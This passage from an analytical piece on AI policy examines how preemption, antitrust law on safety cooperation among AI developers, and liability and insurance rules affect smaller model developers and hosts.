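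The draft would also override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Critics can reasonably say that this high threshold helps the companies with the most powerful models, though it would help a smaller developer with an equally powerful model just as much.

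Amodei defended Anthropic's record that month in a reply to another critic, Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. He also listed strict biological safeguards among the decisions that had cost the company business. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks the draft bill overrides so much state law that it isn't clearly better than no bill. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do.

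Sacrifices of this kind don't prove a company's motives, since it can sincerely care about safety and still prefer rules that suit it. The contents of the laws are better evidence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they seem poorly suited to driving out small competitors. Gomez's warning applies better to the proposals for evaluators and industry standards, which could set requirements that only large laboratories know how to meet.

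OpenAI prefers rules based on a model's capability. Such rules would cover a small company with a dangerous model, which revenue thresholds miss, but that company would have to pay for safeguards out of much less revenue than a large developer has. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

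A slowdown agreed only among the leaders could help Cohere. If three large companies delay their models, a company outside the agreement has time to catch up, and customers have fewer alternatives to its products. But Cohere would suffer if it had to follow the same limits without a say in setting them, or if the leaders used their meetings to agree on prices or on who serves which customers.

### Sharing safety work between competitors

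Smaller developers could gain a lot by sharing one good classifier, or by comparing records to catch an attacker who spreads requests over 20 hosts. American antitrust law allows some of this cooperation. Courts treat agreements on prices or output as illegal almost automatically, but they judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason.

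Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that limits price competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public. An agreement among AI developers to add a common surcharge for monitoring would face the same objection, however well they spent the money.

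Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that uncertainty about antitrust law hurts start-ups most, because they can least afford lengthy legal reviews. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members. The article isn't neutral, since the people who wrote it helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to reduce the uncertainty. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information and assistance to deal with certain dangers, including AI help with biological and cyber weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and theft of models by countries such as China. The bill defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and staff,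 so a large laboratory could lend a small host a classifier and the engineers to install it.

Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model, if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. The department would have to keep these notices secret. That protects sensitive security information, but a small rival might not know that its larger competitors had agreed to delay or limit a model.

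The bill's protection for sharing information and assistance doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up customers, boycotts or exchanging price or cost information. Developers could therefore share a monitoring tool more easily than discuss what monitoring costs them. If they wanted to split the cost of a common service, they could let an independent organisation run it and charge each company according to its traffic, so none would have to show its accounts to the others.

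A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. For a start-up, the cost of proving this could outweigh the value of cooperating. The bill is also not yet law. AIP's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on it after its introduction on July 23. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

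The legal risk has since led to a lawsuit. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed, since competitors can legally say or do the same thing independently. Even a weak case costs money to defend, which a small developer that had joined the discussion could struggle to afford.

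The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance, such as letters in which officials state whether they would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

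Guidance would cost a small company less than an exemption it has to prove in court, if officials published general rules as well as answers to individual requests. But Just Security points out that guidance from federal agencies wouldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, and that individual answers often take months. By then, an attacker could have moved to other hosts.

### Paying for harm after the fact

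Lawmakers can also leave the choice of safeguards to developers and make them pay for the harm they cause. This avoids imposing the same paperwork on everyone, but it has less effect on companies with little money. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. If monitoring costs $2 million a year and halves that chance, it prevents $5 million of expected harm a year.

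A developer with $10 billion in assets could pay for the whole accident, so monitoring saves it $5 million a year and it buys the monitoring. A developer with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so monitoring saves it only $250,000 a year and it does better by going without it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Unlike a fixed compliance cost, liability can therefore favour a small developer over a large one, while victims bear the losses the small developer can't pay.

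The law on who has to pay for harm caused by AI is still changing. A House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In Europe, a revised product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A larger company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree not to reclaim compensation from that firm, which protects the small firm while still allowing the victim to be compensated.

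Compulsory insurance could restore the small developer's reason to monitor. In the example, an insurer covering the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year without monitoring and $5 million with it, so the developer would save $5 million on premiums by spending $2 million on monitoring. But monitoring and insurance together would cost it $7 million a year, or 7 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales. The smallest developers of dangerous models might have to stop selling them. That would reduce competition, but it would also mean those developers had been profitable only because other people carried the risk.

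Insurers may refuse to offer that much cover at any price. The Financial Times reported in October 2025, in *Insurers balk at multibillion-dollar claims faced by OpenAI and Anthropic*, that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source disputed the amount. If OpenAI can't insure itself for a billion-dollar disaster, a small host is unlikely to be able to. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A small firm could have one of these clauses in its business policy and discover it only after making a claim.

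Insurance for everyday failures is easier to find. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, through a start-up called Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it should. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. A start-up selling claims software could probably insure against its assistant giving a policyholder wrong information. A host would find it much harder to insure against a customer using an open-weight model to attack a power grid, and would need records of its monitoring even to apply.
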